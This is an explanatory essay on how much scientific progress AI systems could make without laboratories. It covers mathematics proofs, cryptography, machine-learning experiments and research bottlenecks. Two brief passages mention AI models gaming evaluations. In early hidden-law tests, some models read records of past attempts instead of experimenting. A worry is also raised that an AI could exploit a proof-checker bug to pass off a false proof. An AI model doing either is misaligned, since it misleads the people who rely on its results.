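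ARIA put Albert into five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth and between three and six made-up instruments. Albert had up to 24 hours in each world. ARIA tried each model three times per world and counted the rules in its best attempt:

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | All but one | All |
| Chemistry | All 5 | 2 |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | No more than 3 of 5 in each | No more than 3 of 5 in each |

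Scores rose considerably over about six months of new models. Some of the rules in the last three worlds defeated every model.

These scores are somewhat generous, because ARIA used the best of three attempts and didn't penalize models for guessing wrong rules. In early runs, some models looked through records of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, until ARIA blocked their access.

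Still, the results are evidence against the common claim that language models can only repeat or slightly rearrange rules from their training data. GPT-5.5 found five chemical rules that weren't in any book. Unlike Einstein, it could tell from its instruments which quantities were worth measuring, and its experiments were quick and free. ARIA shows that some models can find unfamiliar laws by experiment, but not that a model can invent a new concept.

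### Can a language model make the jump?

Zahavy argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of inventing general relativity. His argument goes through the three kinds of inference in turn.

He says induction wouldn't have worked, because Newton's theory fitted nearly all the data. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. Mercury's orbit was an exception, but such a system would probably have explained it by adding a hypothetical planet like Vulcan instead of replacing Newton's theory.

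Deduction can't produce the assumptions it starts from. Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. He thinks it could also correct a mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. Einstein and Grossmann had found nearly the right equations by 1913, but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak.

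That leaves abduction, and in particular the equivalence principle. Zahavy distinguishes two forms of abduction, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*. Language models can choose the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a patient, but he thinks they can't invent an explanation that nobody has put into words. Einstein did this by imagining how it would feel to fall, and a language model has never felt anything. Zahavy suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act, so that a system could cut the lift's cable and see what happens.

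Zahavy's point about errors is weaker than it looks. Newton's gravity conflicts with special relativity, so a physicist in 1907 had a contradiction to work on even though the measurements looked fine. Zahavy agrees that a language model might notice such a contradiction, and the contradiction would then be a reason to look for a new theory. Developers train models by reducing prediction errors, but that doesn't mean a trained model can only work on problems where a prediction has failed.

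It also isn't clear that anyone needs to imagine falling to discover general relativity. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises two replies to Zahavy. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations mostly by deduction. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum theory and assumed that a massless particle carries gravity. Nobody could have done this in 1911, because the quantum theory he used didn't exist yet, but it shows that the equations can be reached without the lift thought experiment. Farmer suggests that some new ideas come from recognising that two separately developed things are the same. For example, someone could notice on paper that an object's resistance to a push always matches gravity's pull on it, and ask why.

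Balani and Panda add the example of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light only in fixed amounts. His idea had nothing to do with bodily sensation. They conclude that language models lack physical consequences for being wrong, which would force them to give up a bad rule. Their evidence is that a model's uncertainty about its answers barely changed as questions about causes got harder, while its accuracy fell from 100% to 17%. This is a good reason to distrust the model's confidence, but it doesn't show that the model can't have new ideas.

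Planck is also a poor example of discovery without data. He found his formula in October 1900 by fitting it to new measurements from Berlin, and only then looked for a theory to explain it. Their claim that he had no data pointing towards his idea is therefore doubtful.

### A limit in principle, or weak models?

None of these experiments shows that language models can't make Zahavy's jump. The failure of Hla's model doesn't support him, because Hla gave it the lift, the idea that Zahavy thinks a language model can't produce. The model still failed, at the stage he thinks a modern one could manage. The most likely reason is that it was too weak to do the physics. The orbit-predicting network was small and wasn't trained on text, and changing its design helped a great deal. The two studies of stronger models found weaknesses, but the scores in ARIA's tests were rising quickly, which one wouldn't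 expect from a fixed limit. Both studies used models from the first half of 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

The experiments don't refute Zahavy's claim either. Testing it would require a model trained only on text from before 1907 that could derive general relativity when given the equivalence principle. Researchers could then ask an identical model to derive the theory without the principle. If it repeatedly failed, that would be strong evidence for Zahavy's claim. No existing historical model seems anywhere near good enough to derive general relativity even with the principle.

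There is some indirect evidence from mathematics, where an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit study, considers this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions instead of just searching through possibilities. But Mullainathan also thinks the system was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature and did not make a leap like Einstein's.

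### From laws to predictions

Shalyt and colleagues think there is probably no fundamental limit to AI's creativity. They are more worried that AI research in physics is moving in the wrong direction. People first learned to predict eclipses from repeating patterns, then found laws such as Kepler's, and later explained those laws with deeper principles. AI seems to be going backwards. Early programs such as BACON, from the 1970s, looked for explicit equations in data. More recent successes, such as AlphaFold and the weather forecaster GraphCast, predict extremely well without producing an equation.

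Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into three groups: new solutions and predictions, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. They put general relativity in the third group and list AI discoveries only in the first two.

The trend is real but easy to overstate. As they say, it mostly reflects what people have chosen to build, and forecasting tomorrow's weather, for example, doesn't require a new law of nature. Some newer systems do produce explicit laws, since their list also includes recent formulas that language models found for particle collisions. There may also be no simple law to find for a protein or a storm.

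Their argument about what AI systems lack is stronger. Strange ideas are easy to come up with, but it is hard to judge which ones deserve years of work. Physicists rarely write down how they do this, so a language model has little to learn from. Training may make this worse by rewarding answers that most experts would accept. Einstein, by contrast, spent eight years on gravity when few physicists thought there was anything wrong with Newton's theory.

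Shalyt and colleagues also point out that we could learn about physics as well as AI from tests with hidden laws. If future systems can reliably find simple theories in artificial worlds and rediscover relativity from old books, but can't find the next great theory, the remaining laws may be too complicated to find this way, or impossible to test with existing equipment.

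## Which sciences can be done entirely inside a computer?

In some fields, unlike in the study of gravity, a theory doesn't have to match anything outside the computer. The board game Go is a simple example, because its rules determine what each move does and who has won, so a program can learn by playing against itself. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won all 100 games against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol a year earlier.

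A reasoner doesn't need a laboratory when what it studies is formal or digital and it can check its results inside the computer. Mathematics meets both conditions, as do much of computer science, the mathematical side of cryptography and, less obviously, machine learning. A simulated chemical reaction doesn't, because the real reaction happens outside the computer and may go differently.

### Mathematics in 2026

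In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's conjecture about distances between points, the first time a language model had settled a fairly famous problem. Harder ones soon followed. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a claim from 1939 that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* describes how they did it with a single counterexample in three dimensions. Anyone can check such a counterexample by working out one determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place.

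In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In October it published 722 papers at once. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* explains that the papers fall into 372 groups and that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems.

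The model made progress on 372 problems, about 9% of those it tried. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share of these that it solved completely at 63%, or about 6% of all the problems it tried. They estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider this normal for new mathematics.

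A growing share of these proofs are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A computer accepts a Lean proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Of the October results, 42% had complete Lean proofs.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. It was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which starts out as a simple sum:

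ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum settles to a definite value only if the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann guessed that the real part of s is exactly 1/2 at every other point where the function equals zero.

The zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number n, roughly one number in ln n is prime. Adding up 1/ln n for every number from 2 to a billion gives an estimate of about 50,849,000 primes, roughly 1,700 more than the true count of 50,847,534. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error at a billion can't be more than about 26,000, and in general the error at n can't grow much faster than the square root of n.

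Computers have checked more than twelve trillion nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and all of them are where Riemann conjectured. In most sciences that would be overwhelming evidence, but number theorists have good reason to want a proof, because a pattern can hold in every case checked and still fail later. For example, the logarithmic integral, a standard estimate of the number of primes below a given number, is too high in every count anyone has made. Yet John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low. The first time probably comes at a number with more than 300 digits.

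Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after volunteers had made four checks:

1. **The statement is right.** Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
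3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared what Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several separately written programs checked every step.

The fourth check needed several programs because any one of them might have a bug. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI system might exploit one to pass off a false proof. He had not seen an AI system do this unprompted, but he wrote a new checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. The volunteers used his checker and one other of this kind.

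These checks establish that the hypothesis is true without explaining why. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge posted a short outline, but an expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that it "reads like it was written by an insane person". Mathematicians usually want to understand a proof so that they can use its ideas elsewhere, and understanding this one may take them years.

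Alpöge guided Claude for months to reach the proof, and according to Quanta Magazine, his expertise was necessary, unlike in most of the other recent results. Still, the proof didn't require a laboratory, and it came much sooner than people expected. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof. A panel of skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

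### An operator with nowhere to rest

The invariant subspace problem has a much shorter solution. When a ball spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis. Mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace, and in a space with finitely many dimensions (at least two, and using complex numbers) every linear transformation has one. The problem is whether the same is true in Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional space physicists use for quantum mechanics. There must be a limit to how much the transformation can stretch anything, and the subspace must be closed, meaning it includes its boundary points.

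On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, with Claude as its author, that answers the invariant subspace problem in the negative by constructing a transformation whose only invariant subspaces are zero and the whole space. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), Claude built a sequence of simple transformations on larger and larger finite spaces and took their limit. It drew on a construction from an October OpenAI paper that had solved an easier version of the problem, so Claude was reasoning from very recent work.

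Experts had got this problem wrong before. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer was yes, but someone found a gap within days and they withdrew it. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had helped settle the problem for a wider class of spaces, posted another proof of the same answer. Claude's example shows that his proof was also wrong.

A computer can't check whether the statement in Lean means what people intended, as Anthropic acknowledges in its files, so someone had to check this separately. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) unpacked every definition, confirmed that the statement was about Hilbert space, and ran the proof through three checkers. Checking the statement's meaning is far easier than checking the proof itself, since the statement is only a few lines long.

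Some mathematical questions can't be settled with the usual axioms. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that these axioms can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. More intelligence won't settle it unless mathematicians agree on new axioms.

### Cryptography

Cryptography uses pure mathematics to protect bank accounts and private messages. Much of the encryption on the internet is secure only because nobody knows a quick way to solve certain mathematical problems, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 Peter Shor proved that a quantum computer could factor such numbers quickly. Nobody had a quantum computer that could run his method, but governments and companies have since had to plan for one. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published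 its first standards designed to resist attacks by such a computer.

Two of these standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given place is very hard if you have only an awkward description of the lattice. The standards use lattices with extra structure, which makes them more efficient but might also help an attacker.

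On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results about lattices that an internal Claude model had found. The most prominent was a new quantum attack on some problems involving structured lattices. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), released the same day, an expert panel found that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than older attacks that were already infeasible.

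The result matters because of how the work grows as the problem gets bigger. For example, one method might need 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, and another a trillion times n². At n = 20, the first takes about a million steps and the second 400 trillion. But the second is faster whenever n is more than 51, and if someone reduces the trillion to a thousand, it is faster from n = 19. The panel expects improvements to the attack on lattices, but doesn't know whether they will ever make it useful against the standards.

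The panel advised people to keep moving to the new standards, use the highest security level they can, and combine systems that rely on different mathematics. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the extra structure, and some of its proofs strengthen the case for using those lattices.

Other work produced more urgent findings. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that now protects the internet. The companies told the US government and are keeping the methods secret. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but they plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than intended.

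Some cryptography research can't be done entirely inside a computer. A device can leak its secret key through its response time or power use, and someone has to measure the device to find this out.

### Machine learning as an experimental science

Researchers make progress in machine learning much as Mittasch did with his catalysts, even though the field looks like mathematics. They start with a rough idea of what might help, try it and keep what works. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, a researcher at Google, tested several small changes to the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Some of them helped, but he couldn't explain why, and wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Many of the leading models now use one of these changes.

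Even careful work can be wrong, and the error may go unnoticed until somebody runs a better experiment. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a language model's performance depends on its size and on the amount of text it learns from. They concluded that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make the model about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice when they built some very large models.

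In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and found that a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in computing. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher but trained on over four times as much text. Chinchilla took about the same amount of computing to train as Gopher and did better on nearly every test.

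Experiments inside a computer can also produce results that nobody was looking for. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that a small network learning a kind of arithmetic had memorised its examples within about 1,000 steps of training, but still failed on new ones. Most people would have stopped training there. After nearly a million steps, the network had learned the general rule and got almost all the new examples right.

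By Beisbart's definition, changing and retraining a neural network is a real experiment rather than a simulation, even though it happens in a computer, because the network itself is what the researcher wants to understand.

A neural network is unusually easy to experiment on. A researcher can copy it exactly, change one part, run both copies from the same starting point, and record every number inside them, which no biologist can do with a mouse. So an AI system with enough computing power already has what it needs to do experiments on AI, without handling anything physical.

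AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is an early example. Language models rewrite a program many times, and the system keeps the versions that score best. It made one operation used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. The gain is small, but it speeds up the training of the same type of system that found it.

### Computing power or ideas?

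AI research may need a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a minority of it went on the final training of models it released. Much of the rest went on experiments and unreleased models. If experiments limit the pace of research, a million extra AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to use them.

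Economists describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one resource can stand in for another. At zero, each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing and extra researchers are useless without it. Suppose that researchers and computing matter equally today, the amount of computing stays fixed, and the number of researchers becomes unlimited. If σ is the elasticity and is less than 1, progress can speed up by at most

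2^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Elasticity | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

A small difference in the elasticity therefore changes the answer greatly. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the balance between researchers and computing changed as the cost of each changed. Their basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean researchers can easily replace computing.

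Their second model accounted for the fact that the leading AI systems keep getting bigger, so a full-scale experiment uses more computing every year. This gave −0.10, which is effectively zero and would mean that extra researchers barely help. The two results differ widely, and neither is reliable because the data cover only four companies. The disagreement between them depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

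*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, suggests that small experiments can mislead. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tested important improvements from that period in small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. They traced most of the rest to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the model. A researcher with only a few chips might have thought the transformer was a modest improvement.

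But the team discovered this by training models of several modest sizes and extending the trend, so a careful researcher could have predicted it without a giant computer. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, argues more broadly that computing is less of a limit than it seems. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments, stop failing ones early and make fewer mistakes in their code. They could also make training more efficient to run more experiments on the same chips.

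Epoch AI leans the same way. It thinks AI systems could plausibly improve very quickly once they had automated AI research, since it isn't clear that the bottlenecks are strong enough to prevent it. That seems a fair reading, but the conclusion is weak because nobody has yet measured how much faster a leading company would progress with far more researchers and the same number of chips.

### Quantum gravity

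Theoretical physics differs from mathematics, although theoretical physicists also work with pen, paper and computers. The difference is clearest in the search for a theory of quantum gravity. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of two places at once. General relativity describes the gravity of an object in one place or another, but not in such a combination. Physicists want one theory that covers both quantum mechanics and gravity.

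Physicists have several candidate theories of quantum gravity. String theory replaces particles with tiny vibrating strings, while loop quantum gravity treats space as made of tiny discrete pieces. Farmer (2026) points out in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* that physicists lack the evidence to choose between them. An AI system might produce another candidate, perhaps a better one, and prove that it contains no contradiction, but a consistent theory can still be wrong about our universe.

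Evidence about quantum gravity is hard to get because gravity is so weak. Physicists expect its quantum effects to become strong in particle collisions with about a million billion times the energy of those in the Large Hadron Collider. Nobody can produce such collisions, and neither a theorist nor an AI system can work out their results by reasoning alone.

Physicists have therefore had to judge their theories partly by other theories. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking worked out that a black hole's entropy, a measure of how many internal arrangements it could have, is proportional to its surface area. String theorists have derived the same formula exactly for certain idealised black holes. Supporters of loop quantum gravity have derived it too, after adjusting one constant to fit. But nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole. Hawking's argument implies that a black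 hole as heavy as the Sun has a temperature of 0.00000006 degrees above absolute zero, far colder than the faint radiation that fills space, so its glow is practically impossible to detect.

Observation can still rule some ideas out. In certain versions of quantum gravity, light of very high energy travels slightly slower than other light, and the delay could add up over a long journey. In 2009 NASA's Fermi telescope recorded a burst of gamma rays that had travelled for about seven billion years. One photon of very high energy arrived within a second of the start of the burst, which was too soon for the simplest of these versions.

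Farmer is right that theories must ultimately be tested against nature, but the measurements needed to test them may already exist. Einstein, for example, explained measurements of Mercury's orbit that were already decades old. Physicists have measured about two dozen constants, such as the masses of particles, that no accepted theory explains. If an AI system found a simple theory that correctly gave even a few of them to many decimal places, with no adjustable parameters, that would be strong evidence for the theory without any new experiment.

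The match would have to be precise, though, because clever people can find a reason for almost any number. Arthur Eddington, who had photographed the 1919 eclipse, later argued from pure mathematics that a constant describing the strength of electromagnetism was exactly 1/136. When measurements were closer to 1/137, he found a reason to change the 136 to 137. The modern figure is about 1/137.036.

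## What share of progress could a system without a laboratory make?

There are few fields outside mathematics and computing where researchers can do all their work on a computer, but in every field they do some of it that way. "Share of progress" could mean the share of past discoveries that came mainly from theory, the share of research time that scientists spend thinking, or the share of future results that somebody could reach from the existing record. These shares can differ a lot. Theory might account for a tenth of the great discoveries in chemistry while chemists spend half their hours at a desk, and neither figure would show how many of next year's results already follow from published data.

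### Counting past discoveries

In *There is Nothing so Theoretical as a Good Method*, Greenwald (2012) sorted the science Nobel Prizes of 1991 to 2011 into awards for theory and awards for method, relying mostly on the Nobel Foundation's press releases. Some prizes honoured two separate contributions, so there were 77 awards in all.

| | Theory | Method | Share for theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 8 | 20 | 29% |
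| Chemistry | 4 | 22 | 15% |
| Medicine | 2 | 21 | 9% |
| All three | 14 | 63 | 18% |

Greenwald counts nearly everything that isn't theory as "method", including the detection of the neutrino. Many prizes went to a mixture of theory and method. In 1982 Horst Störmer and Daniel Tsui found a new state of electrons in an experiment, and within a year Robert Laughlin explained it. All three shared the 1998 physics prize, which Greenwald counts as method. He also counts John Pople's prize for calculating the properties of molecules as method, although that work needed a computer and no laboratory.

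Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, covers a much larger set of discoveries, comprising all 533 Nobel discoveries up to 2022 and 228 others from lists of great scientists. He checked whether the main publication for each used observation or experiment. Experiments contributed to 75% of the discoveries, and only 6% used neither experiment nor observation (5% among Nobel discoveries alone). The Nobel figure is much lower than Greenwald's 18%, probably because Krauss excludes a discovery from his theoretical group if it used even one set of observations.

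Neither 6% nor the 25% that used no experiment measures the share of progress a system without a laboratory could make. Krauss puts the double helix in the 25%, but Watson and Crick could not have found it without Rosalind Franklin's laboratory. Pulsars are in the 25% too, and finding them took a radio telescope. On the other hand, he lists among the experimental discoveries Hans Bethe's explanation of how stars produce energy, a problem Kelvin had failed to solve. Bethe worked it out on paper in 1938, using other people's measurements of nuclear reactions.

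Krauss concludes that new tools drive discovery. In *Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026), he counts 149 of the 533 Nobel discoveries, or 28%, as methods or instruments themselves. He also looked at the ten tools that led to the most later prizes, including the electron microscope, the particle accelerator and PCR, which copies small amounts of DNA millions of times. Their inventors were mostly practical people frustrated with an existing instrument. Theodor Svedberg built the ultracentrifuge because his microscope couldn't show him enough about tiny particles, and his student Arne Tiselius then developed electrophoresis because the ultracentrifuge couldn't separate proteins well enough.

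This puts a system without a laboratory at a disadvantage, because it will not run into the failings of instruments it never uses. It can still read other people's complaints about them, and it could design a better instrument for somebody else to build. Krauss's broader claim, that every major breakthrough is at its core a breakthrough in method, is hard to test because he counts mathematics and statistics as methods. By that definition, even a proof about black holes supports the claim.

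Both counts have the same weaknesses as evidence about theory. The Nobel committees usually wait until someone has confirmed a theory, which is probably why Stephen Hawking never won for the radiation he predicted black holes would emit. They gave Einstein his prize for explaining the photoelectric effect, so a list of Nobel discoveries leaves out relativity. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, where laboratories matter least. All these discoveries also came from people, who think slowly and can run experiments. If thinking became thousands of times cheaper while experiments cost the same, researchers would do much more thinking for each experiment, and the past share of discoveries made by theory would be a poor guide to the future share.

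### Amdahl's law

Suppose instead that we ask how research time divides up. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share between them, so the rest of the program soon takes up most of the running time. The same arithmetic works for research. If thinking takes up a fraction p of a project and becomes s times as fast, while everything else stays the same, then

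speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

However large s gets, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

| Share of the project spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 times | 1.42 times | 1.43 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |

If the amount of laboratory work is fixed, a ten-year project with three years of thinking and seven years of laboratory work would still take seven years with an infinitely fast thinker. Nearly all the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed. A superintelligence would finish only about four months before a system that thinks ten times as fast as a person.

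Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) applies a more elaborate model to real research. The company analysed about 207,000 research sessions with Claude and surveyed 528 scientists. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), researchers in biology, chemistry and materials science spend about 40% of their time on physical work. In the model, if AI did everything else, their output would be three to four times as high on the same budget. Output in computing, mathematics and statistics would be 15 to 16 times as high. If researchers fully adopted today's AI, output would be 1.41 times as high in chemistry and about twice as high in computing and statistics.

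These are scenarios, and nobody has observed gains this large. Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 2.5 times when 40% of the work is physical. A model can reach three or four times if it assumes researchers can replace some laboratory work with plentiful reasoning, which is reasonable but hard to measure. The model also doesn't fully account for the cost of equipment and materials.

Researchers' hours also leave out the time spent waiting for experiments. A biologist may spend ten minutes feeding cells and then wait three days for them to grow, writing a paper in the meantime. She would record mostly desk work, but the project can't finish until the cells have grown. For slow experiments, 40% probably understates how much of a project's duration depends on the laboratory.

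### Choosing experiments and running them together

Amdahl's law assumes that the laboratory work stays the same, but a good reasoner would try to change it. Suppose the seven years in the laboratory consist of 28 three-month experiments, run one after another. If the thinking takes no time and better planning makes half the experiments unnecessary, the project takes three and a half years instead of ten, which is 2.9 times as fast. If the laboratory can also run seven experiments at once, the remaining 14 take six months and the project is 20 times as fast.

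If the last of the 14 experiments has to follow patients for two years and can't start until the others have finished, the project takes two and a half years, and the speed-up falls from 20 times to four. Following the patients takes 80% of that time, and neither more intelligence nor more equipment will shorten that part unless someone finds a quicker way to tell whether the treatment works.

Some evidence suggests that better planning can save this many experiments. In hindsight, for example, a filter based on existing knowledge would have ruled out about two thirds of the attempts to make 34 predicted crystals while keeping every attempt that succeeded. In theory, experiments that change many variables at once can save far more.

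Researchers have long run experiments in parallel to save time. With one reactor instead of 24, Alwin Mittasch would have needed roughly 24 times as long to test his ammonia catalysts. But extra reactors cost money, and researchers can't use the result of one experiment to design another that runs at the same time. If the idea behind a batch of experiments is bad, all the results will be bad, so parallel experiments work best when researchers already know roughly what to look for.

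AI is starting to help with the equipment too. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a shared way for AI agents to operate microscopes, robotic arms and other instruments in parallel. Anthropic says it cuts the time needed to connect a laboratory's machines from weeks or months to hours or minutes. A system using it would have a laboratory, so these gains belong under delegated experiments.

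### A growing queue of untested ideas

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026) provides the most direct evidence so far on where research now gets stuck. The study, by researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combines a survey of 637 scientists with 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and a list of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models.

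The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. If they work forty hours a week, that would let them do about a fifth more work, provided every part of their research could expand equally. But about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

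Most of the scientists in the survey named a constraint other than physical experiments or data collection. According to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Mihai Codreanu, nearly a quarter named one of those two, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

Checking AI's work also takes time. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that, of those who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the time saved on checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For a biologist, checking an answer may itself require an experiment, such as making a protein and testing it.

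The scientists in the study were all in the United States or Britain and came from online panels, so frequent users of AI may be over-represented. They described their own bottlenecks, and nobody checked these against records of their projects. Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't measure the quality of the untested hypotheses. He thinks many are worth considering, but the backlog would grow just as fast if AI were producing plausible but worthless ones. About half the scientists said AI pushed them towards safer projects, which is a reason to doubt that many of the untested hypotheses would lead to breakthroughs.

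Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), researchers at OpenAI, raise the same concern about bottlenecks in *Science at the Frontier*. They studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Gains in those tasks may do little for discovery if another essential task is still slow. Even so, 98% of the scientists who answered the study's survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

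### How far can intelligence get around the limits?

Kevin Kelly coined the term "thinkism" in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog, The Technium. He expected machines to become smarter than people and to speed up science, but thought that people who predicted an overnight transformation were confusing intelligence with work. He argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to find out what happens in high-energy collisions, and that biologists would still have to wait for cells and animals to live and age. A fast simulation of a cell doesn't avoid the wait, because someone has to check it against real cells, which develop at their normal speed.

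Kelly was mocking a story in which an AI cracks protein folding in a few hours, orders proteins by email and has working nanotechnology within days. Part of that story has since come true. AI can predict the shapes of most single proteins and help design new ones, and companies make proteins to order. But getting there took about sixty years of other people's experiments, and the nanotechnology hasn't followed. Kelly was right that the problem needed experiments, though anyone who took his essay to mean that such problems would stay hard for computers would have been surprised by AI's success at predicting protein shapes in 2020.

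*Think Twice*, a reply from January 2013, argues that people often fail to make a discovery even when they have everything they need for it. Ancient civilisations had fire and cloth, but nobody is known to have flown in a hot-air balloon until 1783. People ground lenses for many centuries before they built microscopes. A better reasoner might find many more such opportunities, and might learn from ten experiments what a worse one would learn from a thousand. The reply also points out that doctors may not need to understand ageing completely to treat it, just as a mechanic can replace a rusty part without a theory of rust.

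The balloon is a good example, and it was probably not the last of its kind. Some of the other evidence in *Think Twice* is weaker. To show how little information a clever observer needs, it cites a study in which half the people recognised Napoleon from a picture of 42 pixels, or about 168 bits, but those people already knew what Napoleon looked like. Someone who knows 5,000 faces needs about 12 bits to pick one of them out, but knowing any number of faces would not tell them what a stranger looks like. The reply also credits the Second World War with radar and jet aircraft, both of which existed before the war started. Research did speed up during the war, largely because governments paid for enormous numbers of people, factories and test sites.

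In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asks how much more would get done if workers were smarter and everything else stayed the same. Economists ask the same kind of question about adding one worker or one field to a farm. Amodei lists other things that can hold workers back. Cells and machines can only run so fast, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, people and laws cause delays, and some things are physically impossible.

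Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first. He argues that intelligent systems will eventually find ways around many of them, for example by replacing an animal experiment with a quicker one in a dish or by inventing a better instrument. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. That is roughly a tenfold speed-up, far less than the thousandfold one might expect from the speed of thought alone.

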